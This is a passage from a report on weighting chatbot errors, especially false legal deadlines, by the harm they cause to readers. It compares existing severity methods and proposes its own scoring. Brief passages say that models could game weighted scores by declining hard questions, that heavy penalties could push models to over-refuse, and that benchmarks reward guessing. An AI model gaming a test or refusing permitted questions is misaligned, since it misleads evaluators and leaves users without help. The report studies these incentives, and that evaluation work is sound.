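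The scale is a poor guide to harm. An answer that gives 30 days for an appeal instead of 60 would get about 2.5 or 3, because its central claim is wrong, while one that recommends a nonexistent novel could get 4. The top levels are for invented content, so an invented deadline could be graded as more serious than an outdated one, even if both gave the same date and the reader lost the same appeal.

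*Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third idea of seriousness in a test of AI systems for scientific research. An error gets more weight if it concerns a concept with many links to others, since a mistake there can spoil many later steps of reasoning. The weight is $1 + \log(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the number of links. With natural logarithms, a concept with 99 links gets 5.6 and one with a single link gets 1.7. This suits chains of scientific reasoning, but an error about a small local office's filing deadline would get one of the lowest weights because the deadline has hardly any links.

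### Scoring risky wording

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, takes nearly the opposite approach and looks at what an answer would lead a patient to do, without judging whether it is correct. A program searches medical answers for phrases that could cause harm if someone acted on them, such as instructions to stop a medicine, doses, or advice to seek emergency care. Each phrase has a weight, set by hand. The program adds up the weights and divides by a term that grows slowly with the length of the answer:

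$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights}}{1 + \log(1 + \text{length})}$$

If "go to the emergency room" has a weight of 2 and appears in an answer of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the score is $2 / (1 + \ln 21)$, or about 0.49. The score is the same whether the patient asked about hours of chest tightness or a mild fever, although the advice is sound in the first case and probably excessive in the second. "That sounds like indigestion" might score zero because it contains no instruction, even though it could lead the patient with chest tightness to stay home.

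Doshi tested the score mainly on three small models of the FLAN-T5 family, using 200 made-up patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgent warnings in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle one. This doesn't necessarily mean the largest model was more dangerous, because some of the warnings may have been right. A second measure, of how closely an answer relates to the question, doesn't solve this problem, since a wrong answer can be entirely on topic.

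The gap would be worse for deadlines, because a false deadline would score the same as the true one, as with the actionability ratings for patient leaflets. The score could still help evaluators decide which answers to check first. No people graded the answers, so there is no agreement between graders to report, and the weights are one author's judgement.

### Grading what could happen

Doctors are better placed to judge consequences. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, marking sentences the transcript didn't support as hallucinations and relevant details the note left out as omissions. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment. A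 senior clinician settled disagreements, but the article doesn't give a rate of agreement.

| Error | Sentences | Major | Share that was major |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omission | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

Hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. An evaluation that checks only for false statements would miss most of the serious errors in these notes.

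Counting omissions as well as hallucinations can change which prompt a developer chooses. Over 25 notes, one prompt led to 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and another led to 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. A developer who counted only hallucinations would choose the first prompt, although it produced 11 major errors and the second produced 2.

Asgari and colleagues then rated the risk from major errors by combining how often an error occurred with how bad the result could be, from inconvenience for one patient to several deaths. The method comes from safety assessments of medical devices. It doesn't separately rate the chance that the doctor reading the note will spot the mistake. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a test of medical advice to caregivers, defines severity as the consequence of an error if it occurs, not its probability. This is sensible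 as long as someone else estimates the probability.

The grading in *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with procedural facts. The paper presents an automatic checker for chatbots that advise people on Indian consumer law. A language model lists the statements in an answer that the retrieved documents don't support, grades each from 1 to 5 and discards everything below 4. An incorrect but reasonable financial threshold gets 4, while an invented legal process or a referral to the wrong authority gets 5.

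In one example, a chatbot gave the location of a consumer commission (grade 4), two phone numbers for it (grade 5) and a polite offer of further help (grade 1), none of which were in the documents. HalluDetect dropped the offer and reported the other two as errors. It uses the grade to decide which errors to report but doesn't weight the reported errors by severity, so an invented court counts the same as a slightly wrong web address.

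HalluDetect also checks answers only against the documents, so a correct phone number counts as a critical error if the documents don't contain it. Because it doesn't count omissions as errors, an answer like Google's 20-day deadline, which states a real rule without its condition, could pass.

HalluDetect found 81% to 94% of the real hallucinations, depending on the language model it used, but human reviewers confirmed only about 54% of the hallucinations it reported. The reviewers were told to ignore the seriousness grades, so nobody knows whether lawyers would agree with its grades of 4 and 5.

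Evaluators can avoid grading individual errors by giving each topic a weight in advance. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a test of battlefield first aid, uses a weight of 3 for bleeding and breathing, 2 for topics such as preventing hypothermia, and 1 for documentation. If a model answers eight of ten questions and gets two of those eight wrong, one about bleeding and one about documentation, its error score is $(3 + 1)/8 = 0.5$. Graders then have less to disagree about, but every error about bleeding counts as critical, however small it is. A model could also lower its error score by declining hard questions, so the paper recommends reporting the share of questions answered.

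### Older methods from engineering and translation

Engineers have long ranked possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes back to American military engineering in the 1940s. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and typically rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A detection rating of 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

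With made-up ratings, a chatbot's false appeal deadline might score $8 \times 3 \times 9 = 216$ and a disconnected phone number $3 \times 5 \times 1 = 15$. Without the detection rating, the scores would be 24 and 15. Detection accounts for most of the gap because a caller learns immediately that a phone line is dead, while a reader may not discover that a deadline was wrong until it has passed.

Multiplying the ratings is questionable because they only put failures in order, and a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. A rare failure that kills somebody ($10 \times 2 \times 2$) gets the same 40 points as a frequent nuisance ($2 \times 10 \times 2$). Partly for this reason, American and German carmakers replaced the multiplication with a table that puts severity first in their joint 2019 handbook. The team usually agrees on its ratings through discussion, so the final number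 doesn't show how much its members first disagreed. Another team might also rate the same failure differently.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) assesses translations by adding up penalties for errors. A trained linguist marks each error and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Common severity weights are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, meaning an error that makes the text unfit for use or could cause serious harm.

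A 500-word leaflet with three minor errors and one major error gets $3 + 5 = 8$ penalty points, or 1.6 per 100 words. If the translator also got a filing deadline wrong and the linguist rated that error critical, the total would be 33 points, or 6.6 per 100 words. The wrong deadline would account for about three-quarters of the penalty, compared with one-fifth if all errors counted equally.

Linguists often disagree about the type and severity of a particular error, though averages over many passages are steadier. The weights are also conventions that users can change to suit the text, and the weight of 25 for a critical error isn't based on measurements of the harm such errors cause.

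### What fact-checkers consider

Fact-checkers face far more false claims than they can investigate, so they consider what people will do with a claim when choosing which to check. The questionnaire by Sehat and colleagues covers actionability, as well as how far a claim divides society, how believable it is, whether it exploits people's vulnerabilities, and how likely it is to spread. One fact-checker they interviewed pointed out that even a small harm adds up if many people act on a claim.

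A rumour that election day has moved to Wednesday would rate high on actionability, because it tells people when to vote, and high on believability if it seemed to come from an election office. Its rating for spread would depend on how many people shared it. The spread rating needs adapting for chatbots, because hardly anyone forwards a private answer about a deadline, but the system may give the same wrong date to thousands of people who ask separately.

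Sehat and colleagues warn that ranking claims within one category of harm is easier than comparing categories. For example, a grader can easily say that a stated deadline that is 30 days too late is worse than one that is a day too late, but can't easily say how either compares with an opinion such as "your case is hopeless". Fact-checkers' experience doesn't help much with that comparison, because they generally leave out opinions and predictions as impossible to check.

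Four other fact-checkers gave feedback on the questionnaire. Their feedback could show whether they found it useful, but not whether two people would rate the same claim alike. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) admits that consistency is still a challenge for a newer model, which fact-checkers have been trying out since 2024. Fact-checkers using this model ask, in turn, whether the claim would leave people who believed it with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the capacity and motivation to act on it.

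A report of an air crash that gives the wrong exact type of plane does not pass the first question, because readers still understand what happened. A false appeal deadline passes the first question, and it passes the second if even one person believes it. The answer to the third, like actionability, depends on the reader's situation.

Cunliffe-Jones also wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. The same comparison would improve the medical and legal evaluations, which so far rely on what graders think could happen.

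### How much the choice of weights matters

Evaluators can at least check whether their conclusions depend on the weights they chose. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants that handle customer calls, uses weights of 10 for threats to life, 5 for financial loss or fraud, and 1 for poor service. The number of systems rated riskier than a reference system changed under nine different sets of weights, but the main findings, which rest on unweighted error rates, stayed the same.

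*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports a similar check for questions about medical images. Changing the weights for low, moderate and high harm from equal to 1, 3 and 9 barely affected the ranking of the methods compared. But on one set of questions, it roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that a system could handle while keeping its weighted error rate at or below 20%. On another set, that share rose slightly. The exact weights may therefore matter less for choosing the best of several systems than for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use.

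### What the methods leave out

The harm from a false deadline depends on whether the reader acts on it, whether anyone catches the error in time, and how much the reader loses if no one does.

| Method | Chance that the reader acts | Chance that the error is caught in time | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRORQUAKE (Wang) | No | No | Only indirectly, through how wrong the answer is |
| Risky wording (Doshi) | Partly, by looking for instructions | No | Roughly, through the weights of phrases |
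| Clinical notes (Asgari and colleagues) | No | No, the grade assumes that nobody corrects the error | Yes, as harm to patients |
| HalluDetect (Anaokar and colleagues) | No | No | Roughly, but only to filter out minor errors |
| FMEA | Not separately | Yes | Yes, as a rating from 1 to 10 |
| MQM | No | No | Roughly, through three severity levels |
| Fact-checking questionnaire (Sehat and colleagues) | Yes, through actionability and believability | Not separately | Partly, with an emphasis on physical harm |

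None of the methods covers all three. FMEA comes closest, and a team could include the reader's behaviour in its frequency rating by estimating how often a false deadline leads someone to miss the real one, instead of how often a chatbot states a false deadline. The team would then need data on what readers do, which a grader can't get from the text of an answer. Evaluators who scored errors by their likely effect on readers would need the same data or would have to state their assumptions.

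## How to score errors by what a reader would do with them

A score that reflects harm has to account for what readers do with an error. The formula for average harm already does this by multiplying the share of false answers by the chance that a reader acts on one and by the resulting loss. The score below applies the same idea to a test. It is original to this report, not an established method, and its figures are made up unless they come from a named source.

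### From one error to a score

Each false claim gets a weight:

$$w = r \times m \times c$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a reader who hasn't noticed the error acts on it, $m$ is the chance that nobody catches the error in time, and $c$ is the loss if both happen. In the earlier formula only the reader could catch the error, but $m$ also allows for a clerk, a lawyer or a friend who knows the right date. If 90% of unsuspecting readers would act on a false deadline, 60% of such errors go uncaught and the loss is 1,000 dollars, the weight is $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 1{,}000 = 540$.

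The score compares the weight of the errors with the weight of everything the model could have got wrong:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the false claims}}{\text{total weight of all claims tested}}$$

A correct claim does no harm, so the denominator counts it at the weight it would have if it were false. If a question has several possible wrong answers, the evaluator uses the weight of the most harmful one they can foresee. A model that makes no errors scores 0, and a model that makes the most harmful error on every question scores 1. If all weights are equal, the score is the ordinary error rate.

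On a shared test, the denominator of the error rate is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It does affect the ranking if each model decides how much to say. An answer with ten correct deadlines and one false one would then score better than an answer with only the false one, even though the reader misses the same date. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance which claims each question calls for. They should also count a claim as false if the answer leaves out a condition that changes what the reader has to do.

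### Where the three numbers could come from

An experiment can estimate $r$. In the mock claim for £5, $r$ would be the share of people who give up after reading the false deadline, minus the share who give up after reading the correct one. Subtracting the second share accounts for people who would not have claimed anyway. If the shares were 60% and 15%, $r$ would be 45%. The AI Security Institute's experiment measured people's beliefs, but an experiment on deadlines would have to measure whether people claim.

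Estimating $m$ takes several kinds of records. Browsing logs show who looked for another source, and researchers can check whether the page they found gave the right rule. To find out how often other people catch the mistake, researchers could ask people who filed, on time or late, whether they had ever believed a wrong date and who corrected them. That sample would leave out people who gave up.

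The rules often give $c$ fairly directly, for example as a late fee or six months of a benefit. But $c$ is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with the right answer, so for Charles Richmond, the retired welder, it was probably smaller than the annuity payments he lost.

Until researchers collect such data, evaluators have to work with ranges, and multiplying those ranges produces a much wider one. If $r$ could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, $m$ from 40% to 90% and $c$ from $1,000 to $5,000, the weight could be anywhere from $120 to $3,600. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the uncertainty is still too great for an evaluator to honestly publish a single figure.

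### Dates that are too early, dates that are too late, and links

The appeal in the earlier thought experiment has a 60-day limit, costs $5,000 to prepare and is worth $5,000 on average after that cost. If a chatbot gives the limit as 20 days and the reader drops the appeal, she loses the $5,000 it was worth. If the chatbot gives the limit as 90 days and she files on day 80, she loses $10,000, because she has also paid for the preparation.

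The other two numbers may support the opposite conclusion. Many readers who are told "90 days" will file within 60 days anyway. Someone still preparing an appeal may also learn the right date from a lawyer or a court form, while someone who has given up has no reason to check again.

| | "You have 20 days" | "You have 90 days" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the reader acts on it and misses the appeal ($r$) | 60% | 30% |
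| Chance that nobody catches it in time ($m$) | 80% | 50% |
| Loss ($c$) | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Weight | $2,400 | $1,500 |

With these figures, the early date gets the higher weight even though it does half as much harm to each affected reader. If $m$ were 80% for both errors, the weights would be equal. An evaluator who weights every wrong deadline equally is therefore making an implicit assumption about the direction of errors.

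The loss also depends on what else the rules allow. In the October 2026 voting study, Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Michigan also lets people register in person through election day, so a voter who missed the earlier online deadline could still register and vote if they knew they could. In a state without that option, the same mistake could keep them from voting and should get a higher weight.

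A link to the responsible office lowers $m$ only if readers open it and find the current rule. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's small study clicked about 12% of ChatGPT's references. If 12% of readers opened the link and all of them found the right deadline, $m$ for the 20-day answer would fall from 80% to about 70%, and the weight from $2,400 to about $2,110. This reduction would disappear if the link also made the answer look more trustworthy and raised $r$ from 60% to 68%.

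Graders should open each link before they reduce an error's weight. An error linked to Arizona's statute page would deserve no reduction, because that page still showed the old deadline for fixing a signature. Many answers wouldn't qualify for a reduction anyway, since the States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

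### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which are about deadlines. Model A makes 10 errors, 2 of them on deadlines. Model B makes 6, all on deadlines. Model B is better by the ordinary error rate, at 6% against 10%.

If each deadline error has a weight of 10 and every other error has a weight of 1, model A's loss is $2 \times 10 + 8 \times 1 = 28$ and model B's is $6 \times 10 = 60$, so model A is better. Dividing each loss by 280, the total weight of all 100 questions, gives scores of 10% and 21%. Model A's score equals its error rate because it gets a tenth of both kinds of question wrong. Weighting changes a model's score only if the average weight of the questions it gets wrong differs from the average weight of all the questions.

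The choice of 10 matters less than it seems. If a deadline error has weight $w$, the models tie when

$$2w + 8 = 6w$$

which gives $w = 2$.

| Weight of a deadline error | Model A's loss | Model B's loss | Better model |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 5 | 18 | 30 | A |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | A |

Someone choosing between these models only needs to know whether a false deadline does more than twice as much harm as another error. They would make the same choice whether it did 5 or 50 times as much. If one model made fewer errors of both kinds, it would be the better choice whatever the weights were, so there would be no need to estimate them.

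Weighting has a statistical cost, because a few heavy questions decide most of the result. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted questions that would be about as informative:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{280^2}{20 \times 10^2 + 80 \times 1^2} \approx 38$$

So the test of 100 questions is now about as precise as one with 38. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their losses is about 25 points, and the gap is only 32, so chance could easily have produced it. With five times as many questions and the same error rates, the gap would be 160 and its standard error about 55, which would be fairly convincing. A test that weights deadlines heavily should therefore include many deadline questions.

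### When no answer is better than a wrong one

A model that declines every question makes no errors, so it gets a perfect weighted score. To prevent this, the evaluator also has to give credit for right answers. Let a right answer bring a benefit $B$, a wrong one a loss $L$, and no answer zero. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth more than declining when

$$p \times B - (1 - p) \times L > 0$$

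which is the same as

$$p > \frac{L}{L + B}$$

If the loss from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a right one, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is ten times the benefit, it should answer only when it is at least 91% sure.

In the example, model A got 18 of the 20 deadlines right, or 90%, which is just below the threshold. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10, its deadline answers are worth $18 - 20 = -2$ points in total, so readers would have been slightly better off if it had declined them all. Model B's are worth $14 - 60 = -46$. If model B could identify which answers were doubtful and declined 8 of the 20 questions, including 5 of the 6 it got wrong, it would have 11 right answers and 1 wrong one, worth $11 - 10 = 1$ point.

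Counting no answer as zero is a simplification. A chatbot that declines but names the right court office has helped, because the reader can ring the office and get the right date. If the referral is worth $R$, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{L + R}{L + B}$$

With $L = 10$, $B = 1$ and a referral worth half as much as a right answer ($R = 0.5$), the model should be at least 95% sure before it answers. If declining makes people give up or ask a worse source, $R$ is negative. At $R = -2$ the threshold falls to 73%, so a model that is right 80% of the time should answer.

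### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose much the same scoring, but they choose the confidence threshold first and derive the penalty from it. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Using that penalty as $L$ in the formula above, with $B = 1$, gives a threshold of $t$.

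A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means a penalty of 9. For 75%, the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The deadline weight of 10 in the example corresponds to a threshold of 91%, slightly above the strictest threshold the paper lists.

Kalai and colleagues note that some exams for people have long worked this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Nine of the ten popular language model benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. A search tool doesn't remove that incentive, because a model whose search fails still scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to these mainstream benchmarks instead of building another test for hallucinations, since a model that does well on a special test can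 still rank lower on the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards.

They think penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They also acknowledge that their scheme ignores how serious an error is. They propose stating a threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary or random. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one scores better when it is low. Stating the penalty means one model can be best at every level by adjusting how sure it needs to be before answering.

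Their objection is convincing for a general benchmark that mixes chemistry with film trivia, but weaker for a test of deadlines in one court, where the rules limit how much harm a mistake can do and the readers are in similar situations. Evaluators could also combine the two approaches by estimating $L$ and $B$ for each kind of question and stating the resulting threshold in the instructions, perhaps 91% for an appeal deadline and 50% for the years in which Santa Anna was vice president.

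Stating the threshold may not be enough to change what a model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and gain 1 for a right one. The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty made declining most questions the best strategy. An extra instruction to use their own confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

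Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, treating an answer as declined if the model's stated confidence was below it. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models listed. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high for the filter to catch enough mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and its stated confidence was off by 84 percentage points on average.

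The experiment used models available in January 2026 and an exam much harder than most questions about deadlines. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants a chatbot to be careful with deadlines should test how often it declines to answer rather than rely on an instruction alone.

At least one prominent test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), already penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer.

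The benchmark's net score subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is low for deadlines. A model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other 21 still scores 58. If each mistake subtracted 10 points, that model would score −131, while one that declined those 21 questions would still score 79.

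### The voting study with weights

The October 2026 voting figures from Gardner roughly show how weighting affects real results. Bot Mutiny describes the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter as containing errors, so they are probably all among the 13.9% that were outdated or inaccurate. If so, 5.9 of the 13.9 percentage points are potentially serious and the other 8.0 are not.

Potentially serious errors are 42% of the total when all errors count equally. If they have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the loss per 100 answers is $5.9 \times 10 + 8.0 = 67$, and the potentially serious errors account for 88% of it. Correcting every harmless error would cut the product's error rate by more than half but reduce this loss by only 12%.

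Products with the same error rate could also have very different losses. A product with a 13.9% error rate would have a loss of about 32 if serious errors made up 2 percentage points of that rate, and about 104 if they made up 10.

The published summaries don't break the 5.9% down by product, but Claude's error rate of one in three and ChatGPT's of one in ten are enough to test whether weighting could change their order. Suppose that 42% of Claude's errors were serious, as in the whole sample, and that all of ChatGPT's were. With a weight of 10, Claude's loss would be about 161 per 100 answers and ChatGPT's 100, and ChatGPT would stay ahead at any other weight too. Claude could move ahead only if its errors were much milder than average. With a weight of 10, fewer than 22% of them would have to be serious, even if all of ChatGPT's were. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the study's findings,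 and any mistakes in the grading would also affect the weighted score.

### A test on which weights hardly mattered

Weighting doesn't always make such a difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about British building rules. The benchmark has 150 questions, weighted 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weighted error rate has the same form as the score above but leaves out questions the system declined.

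The weights changed the error rate by only about 4%, which would raise a rate of 10% to 10.4%. Across 97 runs, some on documents with planted falsehoods, the average change was half a percentage point. In most runs, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The ratio of the weighted error rate to the ordinary one is the average weight of the questions the system got wrong divided by the average weight of all the questions it answered. The 150 weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57, so at least 86 questions had the top weight of 3. Even if every error had concerned life safety, weighting would have raised the error rate by only $3 / 2.57 - 1$, or about 17%. In the example with models A and B, the average weight is 2.8 and all of model B's errors have a weight of 10, so weighting more than triples its error rate.

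But the observed 4% is well below the possible 17%, so the errors were only slightly concentrated on the questions with the highest weights. That counts against assuming that systems fail mainly where the stakes are highest. The result comes from one system and one set of rules. It measures how much the weights changed an error rate, so we still don't know whether they would change the ranking of several models. Evaluators can calculate this ceiling for their own test before they run it. If it is low, they need more varied questions or a wider range of weights for the weighted score to be very informative.

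### Objections to weighting

Counting all errors equally is also a choice of weights. Any such choice is partly subjective, and a weight such as 10 can look more scientific than it is. This matters more when the result depends on the exact number. Evaluators who set the deadline weight at 5 and at 50 would both choose model A, but evaluators who set it at 1.5 and at 3 would choose different models, and neither could prove the other wrong.

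Graders also have to sort errors into levels before they can weight them, and the choice of levels can greatly change how models rank. Wang regrouped ERRORQUAKE's nine severity levels into seven and then five, and ranked the models again by $b$, which measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. The correlation with the original ranking was only 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, where 1 would mean the same order. Wang had set a requirement of more than 0.85 in advance. An evaluator who compares models on a weighted score should run the same check.

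Heavy penalties could also lead developers to make models refuse too much if evaluators underestimate how useful a right answer is. Suppose a wrong deadline does 10 points of harm and a right one does 3 points of good, but the evaluator gives a right one only 1 point. The test then rewards answering only when the model is more than 91% likely to be right, when the threshold should be 77%. A model that is right 85% of the time would decline, although its answers would have done more good than harm.

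Refusals may also be more common in some languages than others. In the October study, products failed to answer more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. A single average would hide such a gap, so evaluators should count declined questions separately for each language. They should also give more credit to a refusal that names the right office than to a bare refusal, because the reader can then contact that office.

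A score that concentrates on deadlines could also lead developers to neglect baseless opinions, though the formula doesn't require this. If "your case is hopeless" makes as many people abandon a good appeal as "it is too late", and is as hard to catch, it should have the same weight. But deadlines are cheaper to grade, so a test built on a small budget will contain many of them and few opinions. Suppose model A also told 5 users without any basis that their appeals were hopeless. At a weight of 8 each, its loss would rise from 28 to 68 and model B would be ahead again, but a test limited to deadlines would not count these errors.

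Training a model to avoid wrong dates could even make matters worse, because the developer might end up with one that outputs "it is probably not worth appealing" instead of a date. Evaluators could check for this by having lawyers read a random sample of answers, including those the test counted as declined.

Losses also differ between users. A student and a tenant facing eviction might both ask about the time limit for an appeal, but only the tenant has anything to lose. If one in a hundred people who ask stands to lose $1,000 and the rest nothing, the average loss is $10, even though nobody would lose that amount. A threshold based on that average would make the model too cautious with the students and not cautious enough with the tenant. The model would do better to ask why the user wants to know, and a test can include versions of a question in which the user explains.

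If an evaluator measures losses in money, a false deadline that costs a company $50,000 gets a hundred times the weight of one that costs a benefit claimant $500, even if the claimant can't pay the rent as a result. The evaluator could instead measure losses as a share of the reader's monthly income, or calculate separate scores for companies, tenants and claimants. Either choice is a value judgement, and people who use the results should be able to see which one the evaluator made.

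### How to publish a weighted score

Evaluators should fix the weights before testing any model and publish them with the assumptions about $r$, $m$ and $c$ behind them. Otherwise they could choose the weights to pick the winner, since any deadline weight above 2 favours model A and any weight below 2 favours model B. General indexes of AI ability already have public weights. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists the weights for one index, in which the AA-Omniscience test contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Readers who think hallucinations should count for more can see which weight to change.

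Raschka also dates the figures because Artificial Analysis revises the tests and the results. Dating the figures is even more important for deadlines because the rules also change, as Arizona's will in 2027.

Evaluators should report the weighted score next to the ordinary error rate and the share of questions the model declined to answer. Without them, readers can't tell whether a good score comes from knowing the rules or from saying very little. Evaluators should also publish the number of errors of each kind, split into dates that were too early and dates that were too late. A tenants' advice service could then apply weights that suit its own clients without rerunning the test.

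Before naming a best model, evaluators should recalculate the ranking across the range of weights they consider plausible, allowing for chance at each one. If the same model leads at every weight, disagreement about the weights doesn't affect which model is best. If the top model changes, they should publish the weight at which it does, so that people choosing a model can decide whether a false deadline would harm their own users more or less than that weight implies.
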